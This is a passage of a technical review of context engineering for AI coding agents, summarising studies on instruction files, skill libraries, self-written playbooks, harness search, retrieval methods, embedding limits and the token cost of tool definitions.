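Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai tested whether these files help agents finish tasks (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026). They used four agents: Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first set of tasks was 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues in popular Python projects, where a solution counts if it passes a set of tests. None of those projects had an instruction file, so each agent generated one with its recommended setup command. To study files written by human developers, they built a second benchmark, CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that already had instruction files.

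Compared with having no file, generated files slightly lowered the success rate and developers' files slightly raised it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Developers' files did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038), and both kinds raised costs.

The text of the file accounts for little of that increase. Developers' files averaged 641 words, or about 850 tokens, which would cost less than two cents over a 50-call task at Claude Fable 5.2's cached prices. The increase came mostly from extra work. Agents ran more tests and searched and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with developers' files than with none. Agents also followed the files' instructions. For example, they ran uv, a tool that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Most of the files contained overviews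 of the code, but these did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured running time and token use but did not score correctness. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small changes from 10 projects with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. The file cut median running time from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens, while input hardly changed. The researchers inspected 50 tasks by hand, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

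Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions on tasks from three Python projects: no file, the full file in every context, and topic files that the agent could choose to open. Neither way of supplying information clearly changed how often Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded. Khatri found that in the failures closest to passing, the agents had chosen a poor design or connected the code incorrectly, which no fact in the file would have fixed. The experiment is too small to be conclusive on its own. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

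| Tasks and agents | Who wrote the files | Effect on success | Effect on cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, four agents | the agents | down 0.5% | cost up 20% |
| 138 CTXBench tasks, four agents | the agents | down 2% | cost up 23% |
| 138 CTXBench tasks, four agents | developers | up 2.4% | cost up by at most 19% |
| 124 small changes, Codex | developers | not measured | median time down 29% |
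| 15 tasks, Claude Code | developers | 53.3% to 55.6% | no clear change |
| 17 tasks, Codex | developers | 58.8% to 56.9% | no clear change |

These studies agree that any effect on success is small, but they disagree about efficiency, and neither who wrote the files nor which model was used explains why. Lulla's and Gloaguen's teams both tested developer-written files with Codex on closely related models, yet in Gloaguen's tests GPT-5.2 took 13.6 steps per task with the file and 12.1 without. Khatri suggests that studies with different agents find different effects because the same task may be borderline for one agent and trivial or impossible for another. That could explain conflicting results on success, but Lulla and colleagues never measured success.

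The contents of the files are a more likely explanation. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. On a project with fast tests, attempts with a file took longer. These differences come from a handful of tasks and are not statistically significant, but they fit the other findings. Instructions save time when they steer an agent away from slow work, but add to the cost when they require thorough testing.

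These experiments all measure whether the code passes tests, but a main reason for writing such files is to make the agent follow project rules, such as using a naming style or avoiding a forbidden library. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reviews several experiments on compliance. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found that the file's structure had no detectable effect on whether the agent obeyed it. ContextCov turned the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model, which raised compliance from 67.0%, with the same rules in the prompt alone, to 88.3%.

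Following an instruction file causes problems when the file is out of date. In an experiment by Xu and Wu, which the same paper reviews, Claude Code and Codex followed a stale instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the current code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Agents can also miss an instruction entirely. In another experiment, a policy was in a separate file that the harness did not load automatically, and agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder.

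### Skill files and loading in stages

A skill file contains instructions for one type of task, such as filling in a company's expense forms. In the format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025, a skill is a folder with a required file named SKILL.md and optional scripts, templates and reference documents. The harness loads it in stages, an approach Anthropic calls progressive disclosure:

1. At the start of a session, the context holds only the name and a short description of each installed skill.
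2. If the model decides that a description fits the task, it asks for that skill, and the harness adds the full text of SKILL.md to the context.
3. That text can refer to further files and scripts, which the model opens or runs only if it needs them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured more than 767,000 public skills and found that the median SKILL.md has about 1,200 tokens. An agent with 100 skills of that size would need 120,000 tokens to load them all. Loading only the descriptions would take 5,000 tokens if each had 50, and opening two skills would add 2,400. The harness appends the opened text to the end of the context, so the cached part stays valid. Anthropic has moved detailed instructions on reviewing and verifying code from Claude Code's system prompt into skills.

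Staged loading saves space by making the model choose which skill to open from a sentence or two. The model may therefore overlook the right skill or open the wrong one, which can't happen when the instructions are in the system prompt.

### SkillsBench: what the right skill is worth

Li and colleagues first measured how much skills help when the right ones are available. Their benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, aiming for three attempts at each task without skills and three with human-written skills for that type of problem. The instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find and open them on its own. A program scored each attempt as pass or fail.

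With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. To compare strong and weak models, the researchers also calculated the normalised gain, the share of failures that skills removed:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without).

For Codex with GPT-5.5, this is (0.665 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468), or 37%. Gains also varied by harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, which is open source.

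| Group of tasks | Gain from skills, in points |
|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 |
| One skill supplied | 18.0 |
| Two or three skills | 19.0 |
| Four or more skills | 10.1 |
| Compact skills | 19.0 |
| Standard-length skills | 21.5 |
| Detailed skills | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive documentation | 0.7 |

The figures for number and length suggest keeping skills few and short, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because tasks with four skills may have differed in other ways from tasks with one. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In these cases, the skill typically prescribed one heavy procedure with no guidance on when to skip it, and the agent gave up a simpler method that worked.

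The average gain probably overstates what a typical skill would do, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The most helpful skills also contained details of the file formats that the scoring program checks, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to submit an answer. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment had no control with irrelevant text of the same length. Li works at BenchFlow, the company behind the software that ran the tests.

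On three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before solving each task. It scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while human-written skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same combinations. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took the place of work on the task, and sometimes the skills were wrong but written with confidence.

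Who wrote the text and what kind of task it was for explain most of the gap between these results and those for instruction files. In both *SkillsBench* and *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, text that a model wrote before attempting the work did worse than human-written text. Human-written text helped most when it supplied a procedure that the model lacked. All the instruction-file studies covered software engineering, which was among the fields with the smallest gains. Overviews of a code base mostly repeated what the agent could find for itself.

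### Choosing from a large library

*SkillsBench* supplied suitable skills with each task, but an agent in ordinary use has to choose from whatever its user has installed. *SkillFlow* (2025) tested a search system on a library of about 35,000 skills. The system retrieved 61.8% of the skills that matched the benchmark's tasks. Agents then used 68.8% of the skills it offered, close to the 69.2% they used when given the matching skills directly. If the two rates are independent, agents would receive and use about 43% of the matching skills.

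The short descriptions are part of the difficulty. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites work on a system called SkillRouter, which found that names and descriptions omit information needed to pick the right skill and that searching the full text worked better. Full-text search is compatible with staged loading, since a search program can read every skill in full while the model's context holds only the few it selects. *Learning by Doing* (2026) notes that a search by topic can also return a skill whose preconditions don't match the task. Its system first removes every skill that is retired, has an unresolved conflict or doesn't apply, then ranks the rest.

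*SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes comparing no skill, a hand-picked skill and a skill chosen automatically from an installed library, with and without memory of earlier work. The November 2026 version describes the design but has no results yet. Comparing scores between existing papers is risky because the tasks in *SkillsBench* have changed. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), 79 of the 87 tasks in version 1.1 were among the 86 that an earlier paper used, and some of those 79 have since been changed.

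### Playbooks that a system writes for itself

Although self-written skills failed, *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from instructions that a model wrote after attempting tasks and seeing what happened. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and the AI company SambaNova designed the method, called ACE, to avoid two failures of earlier systems that revise their own prompts.

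Brevity bias is the tendency of such systems to settle on short, general instructions. One system for writing software tests kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which omits everything specific to the code. Context collapse happens when a model rewrites all its accumulated notes at once and loses most of them. In the paper's example, a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and scored 66.7% on a set of tasks. At the next step the model rewrote the notes into 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no notes.

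ACE keeps its playbook as a list of separate entries. Each has an identifier, a short piece of advice and two counters, for how often the entry helped and how often it did harm. The system updates the list after each task:

1. The generator, a model with the current playbook in its context, attempts the task and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector, a second model call, reads the record of the attempt and works out lessons from what succeeded and failed.
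3. The curator, a third call, turns the lessons into a few new or revised entries.
4. An ordinary program, with no model involved, appends the new entries and updates existing ones in place.
5. The program removes near-duplicates. To find them, it compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It can do this after every update or only when the playbook outgrows the context window.

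Because no model ever rewrites the whole list, one bad step can't erase it.

### How one lesson enters, merges and goes wrong

In an invented example, an agent that handles email through a mail service is asked how many unread messages there are. It searches, gets 20 results and answers 20, but the right answer is 57. The reflector concludes that the service returns results in pages, and the curator writes entry mail-07: "Search returns 20 messages per page. Request further pages until one comes back empty." Both counters start at zero.

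Some tasks later, the reflector draws the same lesson from a search for flagged messages, and the curator proposes "Always go through every page when searching mail." The program drops the proposal because its embedding is very close to that of mail-07. By then, the helpful counter of mail-07 has reached 6.

Then the mail service changes so that a request beyond the last page returns the last page again. An agent that follows mail-07 now never sees an empty page and runs until its time is up. The generator marks the entry as harmful, and the curator adds mail-31, which advises stopping when a reply contains no link to a next page. The two rules contradict each other, and the outdated one has been marked helpful six times and harmful once. In Liu's experiments, contradictions of this kind did more damage than any other added text. The duplicate check could make things worse, because the two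 entries look alike and it might keep the wrong one. The safest repair is for the curator to revise mail-07 in place and reset its counters. *Learning by Doing* describes another safeguard for skills, a search that never returns one with an unresolved conflict.

This error was at least visible, because the agent got stuck. If the service had instead started omitting older messages, the agent would have reported a wrong count, and with no correct answer to check it against, the counter for mail-07 would have gone up.

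### ACE's results and later tests

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. They also tested it on two benchmarks of financial documents: FiNER, in which the model labels items in a report, and Formula, in which it does calculations. In the offline setting, the system builds its playbook from training tasks before the test. In the online setting, it updates the playbook after each test task.

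| | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE offline, with correct answers to learn from | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE offline, without them | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE online, without them | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

AppWorld tasks involve running code, which shows the agent whether a step worked, and ACE did almost as well there without the correct answers as with them. Labelling a financial report gives the agent no such feedback, and on FiNER the online playbook made results worse than having no playbook. Whether a self-written playbook helps depends largely on the quality of the feedback. This may also be why self-written skills did badly in *SkillsBench*, where the agent wrote them before it had any feedback.

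In the paper's headline comparison on online AppWorld, ACE scored 59.5 and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9, but ACE started with a playbook built from training tasks. Without that playbook, ACE scored 56.1, which cuts its lead from 7.6 points to 4.2. Most of ACE's offline gain came from its basic design. It gained 12.7 points without the reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks, compared with 17.0 for the full system.

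ACE produces long playbooks. Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with detailed contexts and can pick out what matters themselves, whereas Anthropic prefers the smallest useful set of tokens. Zhang and colleagues concede that some tasks, such as answering questions from encyclopaedia articles, often benefit more from concise instructions. Long playbooks cost less than their length suggests, because 91.8% of ACE's input tokens came from the cache in a test with GPT-5.1.

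Later comparisons come mostly from developers of competing methods. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested ACE on three text-classification datasets with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. ACE reached 40.9% with 50,800 extra tokens of context, while showing the model all the labelled examples reached 40.8% with 12,300. On nine other datasets, ACE averaged 70.2% and a prompt with 32 examples averaged 69.6%. The test is not fully independent, since Zhang co-wrote both papers. The results don't contradict the gains on AppWorld, because classification gives an agent few procedures to learn, but they do suggest that plain examples are the baseline that methods like ACE need to beat.

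*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes MCE, a rival to ACE in which the model also revises its method of building contexts. Its developers report that it trains 13.6 times faster than ACE and produces contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. In Lee and colleagues' table, MCE scored 40.0%, slightly below ACE, using about half as many tokens.

### Searching for a better harness

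ACE changes the entries in a playbook but leaves the program around the model as it is. Meta-Harness, the system that gives Lee and colleagues' paper its name, changes the program. This is close to the search in Mei and colleagues' formula, which looks for the functions that build the best contexts over many tasks. Here, a coding agent does the searching:

1. The researchers supply a few existing harnesses and a set of tasks for the search.
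2. A program runs each harness on those tasks and saves its code, its scores and a full log of every run in a folder.
3. The coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through the folder, works out why earlier versions failed and writes new ones.
4. The program tests the new harnesses and saves their results, and the cycle repeats.

A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds, and the researchers then score the best ones on tasks that the search never used. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, so the coding agent has to look through the folder and open files selectively. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round.

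The search worked much better with the full logs. When the coding agent saw only code and scores, its best harness reached 41.3% on the classification tasks used for the search. Adding model-written summaries gave 38.7%, and access to the full logs gave 56.7%. The summaries seem to have dropped the details that explain a failure, a loss similar to the one ACE tries to prevent in playbooks.

On held-out classification tasks, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, 7.7 points more than ACE, while using less than a quarter as much extra context. It beat ACE by 16 points on predicting criminal charges and by 9 on identifying diseases from symptoms, but trailed it by 2 on a chemistry task. On the nine datasets not used in the search, it beat ACE by 2.9 points.

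The coding result is weaker. TerminalBench-2 has 89 difficult command-line tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 for the search and the final score. With Opus 4.6, their harness passed 76.4%, against 74.7% for the best hand-built harness they had started from, a difference of one or two tasks. They checked the code for text copied from specific tasks, but a harness can also overfit a benchmark in subtler ways.

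*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter model to edit its own harness as well as solve the tasks, instead of using a separate coding agent. It reports results comparable to Meta-Harness's on the same classification tasks. The training also changes the model's weights, so the improvement can't be credited to the harness alone.

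## Retrieval: loading documents in advance or letting the model search

Standing instructions stay the same from task to task, but most questions also need text that depends on the question. Retrieval finds outside information and places it in the context. With advance retrieval, a program picks passages that look relevant and inserts them before it calls the model. With agent-driven search, the context starts with little more than the question and some search tools, and the model searches for what it needs over several calls. Anthropic calls this a "just in time" strategy, because the context holds only file paths, links or stored queries until the model loads the content.

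### How a program picks passages

Developers call the usual form of advance retrieval retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It works as follows:

1. A program splits every document into chunks, often a few hundred tokens long. Cutting at a fixed length can split a function in two, so some code tools cut at the edges of functions and classes.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, also called a vector, and the program stores the vectors in an index.
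3. When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector q in the same way.
4. The program scores each chunk's vector d by its cosine similarity to the question, q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
5. The program places the k highest-scoring chunks in the context with the question and calls the model. Some systems first have a slower model reorder the candidates.

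The first two steps happen once and are cheap. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) spent less than a dollar embedding 15 Python projects, the largest with about 861,000 lines. When a file changes, only its own chunks need new vectors. But someone has to run software that detects the change, and until it does, the index returns the old version.

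Keyword search needs no vectors. The ranking formula BM25 scores a document by how often it contains the question's words and gives rare words more weight. The command-line tool grep reads the current files each time it runs and prints every line that matches a pattern.

An agent can also use an embedding index as one of its search tools, so when to search and how to match text are separate choices. Most of the published tests compare search tools that an agent uses in a loop.

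### One question, both ways

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, gives the example of a user who asks "where do we handle authentication?" when the answer is in middleware/session.ts, a file that doesn't contain the word "authentication". The token counts below are round numbers for illustration and leave out the system prompt and the question.

With advance retrieval, the program embeds the question and selects the five closest chunks, each 300 tokens long. They include a chunk of session.ts, because code that checks a login session is close in meaning to "authentication". The program adds the chunks to the prompt and calls the model, which answers.

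With agent-driven search, the model has only the question at first:

1. It runs grep for "authentication". The result is 600 tokens of lines from the documentation and old release notes.
2. It tries "login", "session" and "cookie", which returns 1,800 tokens of matches, several of them in session.ts.
3. It opens session.ts, which has 2,500 tokens.
4. It answers.

If each of the three commands takes 100 tokens to write, the context grows to 700, then 2,600, then 5,200 tokens, and the model rereads all of it on each call.

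| | Advance retrieval | Agent-driven search |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 4 |
| Tokens in the context at the end | 1,500 | 5,200 |
| Tokens read over all calls | 1,500 | 8,500 |

The agent used more tokens, but it saw the whole file and recovered from a failed first search. If the five chunks had missed session.ts, the model could not have searched again. Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, measured how much repeated searching helps. They gave a search tool the text of a bug report and had an oracle pick the correct files from its top ten results. This setup scored 59.7 out of 100, while a small trained model that could search repeatedly, with no oracle, scored 67.3.

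Agents don't always stop searching when they should. *JET* (2026) forced agents to answer a question about a code base after every search step. On many questions, the agents kept searching after their answers had stopped improving.

### Tests of search by meaning against search by keyword

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about their 15 projects, using two agents. One agent searched an embedding index and opened files. The other had a sub-agent, a separate model run with its own context, search with grep and return a short result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and on a sample of 800 it agreed with the majority of three engineers 84% of the time.

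Lasbordes and colleagues trained models of under two billion parameters to find the files that a bug fix has to change. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of the correct files that a model found with the share of the files it named that were correct. The researchers' company, LightOn, makes colgrep, the semantic search tool in the test.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 using an embedding index with the same model in Claude Code, where it had terminal tools such as grep but no index. Both were tested on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 research questions over about 100,000 documents. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues at PwC, 2026) tested both kinds of search on 116 questions about long chat histories.

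| Test | Index search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, four models, code questions | 65.2% | 46.2% |
| Lasbordes and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, finding Python files | 67.3 (F1) | 63.8 (F1) |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, research questions | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| Sen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, first experiment | 83.6% | 93.1% |
| Sen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, second experiment | 92.2% | 89.7% |

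The code tests favour the index and most of the document results favour keywords, but the material is probably not the main reason.

The largest gap in the table comes partly from the sub-agent. The grep agent failed outright 990 times and the index agent 631 times. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues traced 414 of the grep agent's failures to the hand-off between the main agent and its sub-agent, which is more than the whole difference of 359. Their test is therefore good evidence against this way of delegating a search, but much weaker evidence against grep. Much of the gap also comes from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 89.3% of the questions with the index and 39.7% without it. The gap for the other three models was 6 to 11 points. The index was cheaper on every model, with an average cost per correct answer of $0.32, compared with $0.74 for grep.

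Weak models gain more from search by meaning. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found 26% of the right files with grep and 57% with colgrep, which searches by meaning, because with grep it had to guess the names a project uses. After training, it found 71% with grep and 73% with colgrep. On the harder task of naming the exact function to change, the trained grep agent had an F1 score of 25.1, compared with 9.5 for the colgrep agent.

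Li and colleagues' agents were strong enough to guess well, and the terminal agent's advantage came mostly after it had found a relevant document. It answered 176 questions that the index agent got wrong, and in 142 of those the index agent had also found at least one of the right documents. The index agent saw the passages the index returned, whereas the terminal agent could search within a document for a name or a date and follow it up. The harness changed along with the search tool, so the search tool may not explain the whole difference. A second test, with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 of the questions, used a simpler terminal harness and gave the agent only grep and a file reader. The agent scored 61%, against 45% with the embedding index, and cost less per question.

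The size of the collection also matters. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated ones, the terminal agent's accuracy dropped by 13.6 points and its tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 per question. At 400,000 documents it scored 37.5%. In code, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found the opposite trend, and the index's lead was smaller in larger projects. Folder and file names may explain the difference, because they help an agent find its way through a large project and a collection of web pages has no equivalent.

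Sen and colleagues' results show how much the harness can matter. With the same keyword search and chat histories, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in PwC's own harness, Chronos, and 76.7% in Claude Code. However, the second experiment repeated the Claude Code setup and got 94.0%. This 17-point difference between two runs of nominally the same test is larger than most of the effects the test was meant to measure. Chronos also opens every session with 15 passages from vector search, even for its "grep-only" agent.

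Companies that sell search tools report smaller gains in use than on benchmarks. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain) reports that adding Cursor's embedding search to grep raised accuracy on questions about code by 12.5% on average. In a trial with Cursor's users, adding embedding search increased the share of the agent's code that users kept by 0.3%, or by 2.6% in projects of 1,000 files or more. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports 2% less time per task and no change in quality. Amazon's cloud division also sells vector search, but its researchers found in *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026) that an agent with only keyword search reached over 90% of the scores of a RAG system on document questions.

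Together, the tests support giving an agent both tools when the material is stable enough to index. Claude Code uses no index and, apart from the project's instruction file, finds everything with file-name search and grep, which Anthropic says avoids stale indexes. Anthropic acknowledges that searching during the task is slower than fetching prepared data, and suggests that loading some material in advance may suit work where content changes less, such as law or finance.

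### What a single vector cannot rank

Most embedding models squeeze a whole chunk into one vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on what such vectors can do. Suppose a collection has n documents and users may want any set of k of them. For each set there must be a query vector that scores its k documents above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ. The argument assumes that all vectors have length 1, and runs as follows:

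1. Take two different sets. Each contains a document that the other lacks, so the two query vectors must rank those two documents in opposite orders.
2. To do this with the required gap, the query vectors must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap.
3. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In d dimensions, the large ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so it can hold at most that many.

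The number of possible sets, written C(n, k), can't exceed this limit, which gives

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 52 dimensions to cover every possible set of 10 documents, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions, so the bound alone doesn't limit a system that retrieves ten passages.

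Real embedding models fail well before they reach the dimension limit. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct answers. The best single-vector models struggled to include even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100, while BM25 was nearly perfect. The dimension limit can't be the cause, because vectors optimised directly for the 46 documents that matter needed only 12 dimensions. But BM25's score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses".

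Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced much of the problem to how models turn questions into vectors. They froze the document vectors and calculated the best possible query vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents, but the vectors models produced rarely retrieved more than half. Training on sample questions didn't fix this. On LIMIT, a trained Qwen3 model was perfect on the questions it had seen but retrieved only 6.8% of the right documents on new ones.

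A multi-vector model, which keeps a separate vector for each token, retrieved 99.8% on the same new questions. Such models match each token of the question to its closest token in the document and add up the scores. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some queries with several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, single vectors need exponentially many dimensions and multi-vector models don't. In their shopping test built on such queries, multi-vector models still did about twice as well as single-vector models after both had been trained on the task.

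### Relevant passages that are not enough

A passage can be on the right subject and still not answer the question. The chunk of session.ts that checks a login doesn't show how long a session lasts if another file sets the limit. The problem is worst for questions that combine facts from several places, because a search for the question's wording may find the first fact and miss the next.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measured how many chunks a system has to fetch to cover all the evidence for a question:

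| Size of the material | Questions needing one step | Questions needing two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 2 chunks | 10 chunks |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 chunks | 92 chunks |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 96 chunks | 890 chunks |

Many RAG systems fetch five or ten chunks. Full coverage takes 890, about 202,000 characters or roughly 50,000 tokens, which is still only a twentieth of the material. But most of those chunks are not evidence, and many will resemble it, which is the kind of text that hurt performance in Chroma's tests.

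Models often fail to notice when retrieved text is missing something they need. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text was enough to answer them. When it wasn't, all the models tested, which are now old, often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They also declined less often with retrieved text than without any, so a few relevant passages can make a model more willing to guess. In Li and colleagues' 2026 test, the index agent found only some of the right documents for 83 of the 176 questions it lost to the terminal agent.

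### Passages that contradict each other

Similarity scores don't measure whether a passage is true or current. A company's 2024 and 2026 refund policies share almost every word, so both score high for a question about refunds, and the model receives both. Liu's experiments with competing codes showed that conflicting statements harm a model's answers when nothing marks the right one.

Sen and colleagues' chat histories come closer to ordinary use. One category of question asks about facts that changed during the conversations, so the history contains both an old statement and a newer one. The agents could search dated records of events as well as the messages. Five models answered between 78% and 94% of these questions correctly, about as well as they did on the whole test. The scores suggest that the category has only about 18 questions, and Sen and colleagues did not run the same questions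 with the outdated statements removed, so the effect of the contradictions is unknown. Still, the results suggest that current models can often choose between conflicting passages when they can see which is newer. A program that strips dates and version numbers while chunking removes that information.

If someone maintains the documents, deleting superseded ones before indexing prevents conflicts between old and new versions. This doesn't help when two current sources disagree, in which case the system can only show the model both passages and identify their sources.

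### Is RAG dead?

Now that context windows hold a million tokens, some developers argue that a program can skip retrieval and put the whole collection into the context. One result from Weller and colleagues supports this. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 relevant documents from the LIMIT dataset and all 1,000 questions in a single call, and it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the right documents among the same 46.

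The usual objection is cost. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), loading everything took about 248,000 input tokens per question and $0.118 on average, while RAG took about 8,500 tokens and half a cent. Prompt caching changes this comparison, because a collection at the top of the context stays the same from question to question, whereas retrieved passages differ each time. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, 8,500 fresh tokens cost about $0.068. If each question comes soon enough after the last to find the cache intact, the costs of full loading are:

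| Collection | Storing it once | Each later question | Cheaper than retrieval in total from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | $0.50 | $0.01 | the 9th question |
| 248,000 tokens | $2.48 | $0.05 | about the 130th question |
| 1,000,000 tokens | $10.00 | $0.20 | never |

These savings depend on material that rarely changes, since an edit breaks the cache.

Context rot also limits how much text is worth loading, to well below the size of the window. Loading everything in advance therefore makes most sense when people ask many questions in a row about a manual, a contract or a small code base of some tens of thousands of tokens.

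Retrieval also works poorly for questions about a whole collection, such as how many contracts contain a certain clause, because a few retrieved passages can't answer them. *CorpusQA* (2026) tested such questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a million tokens of documents, RAG scored 17.4 and an agent that kept a memory of the text scored 45.0. At four and ten million tokens, RAG nearly failed, while the memory agent still worked. At ten million, the collection was too large to load into the context window.

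The review *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) makes the same distinction. Full loading suits evidence spread evenly across the documents, while RAG suits evidence in a few places, if the search finds it. Some systems choose between the two for each question. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes routers that try retrieval first and load the full text only when the retrieved passages look insufficient, which brings quality close to that of full loading at a lower cost. Such a router must recognise when the passages are insufficient, a judgement that the models in *Sufficient Context* often got wrong.

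## Tools: the space their definitions and results take up

Search tools such as grep are part of the context too. A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model asks for it, such as a file search, a database query or a command that sends an email. The model never sees the function's code. It sees a definition with three parts: a name, a description, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. Here is a short one:

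```
{
  "name": "get_expenses",
  "description": "Return one employee's expense line items for a quarter.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "user_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Employee ID, e.g. emp_123"},
      "quarter": {"type": "string", "enum": ["Q1", "Q2", "Q3", "Q4"]}
    },
    "required": ["user_id", "quarter"]
  }
}
```

To use the tool, the model writes its name and a value for each argument. The function's output then joins the context.

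This definition has about 370 characters, or roughly 90 tokens, so a hundred like it take up about 9,000 tokens before any work begins. Many real definitions are much longer. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) describes an agent connected to five services whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that 120 of Alibaba Cloud's network tools take up between 56,000 and 166,000 tokens, depending on the model. Two experiments used tools with much shorter definitions. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 315 tools built for its tests, and *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) combined 42 simulated tools with 158 real ones from a public catalogue.

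| Tools | Tokens per definition | A hundred definitions |
|---|---|---|
| *ComplexMCP*, 315 tools | 95 | 9,500 |
| Rai, 200 tools | 235 | 23,500 |
| Anthropic, 58 tools from five services | 950 | 95,000 |
| Alibaba Cloud, 120 network tools | 470–1,380 | 47,000–138,000 |

Prompt caching lowers the price of this text, but it still takes up space in the window. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 95,000 tokens of definitions cost $0.95 to store in the cache and $0.93 to reread over 49 further calls. The total of $1.88 is more than the cost of all the input in the earlier 50-call example, which was $1.65.

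### The Model Context Protocol

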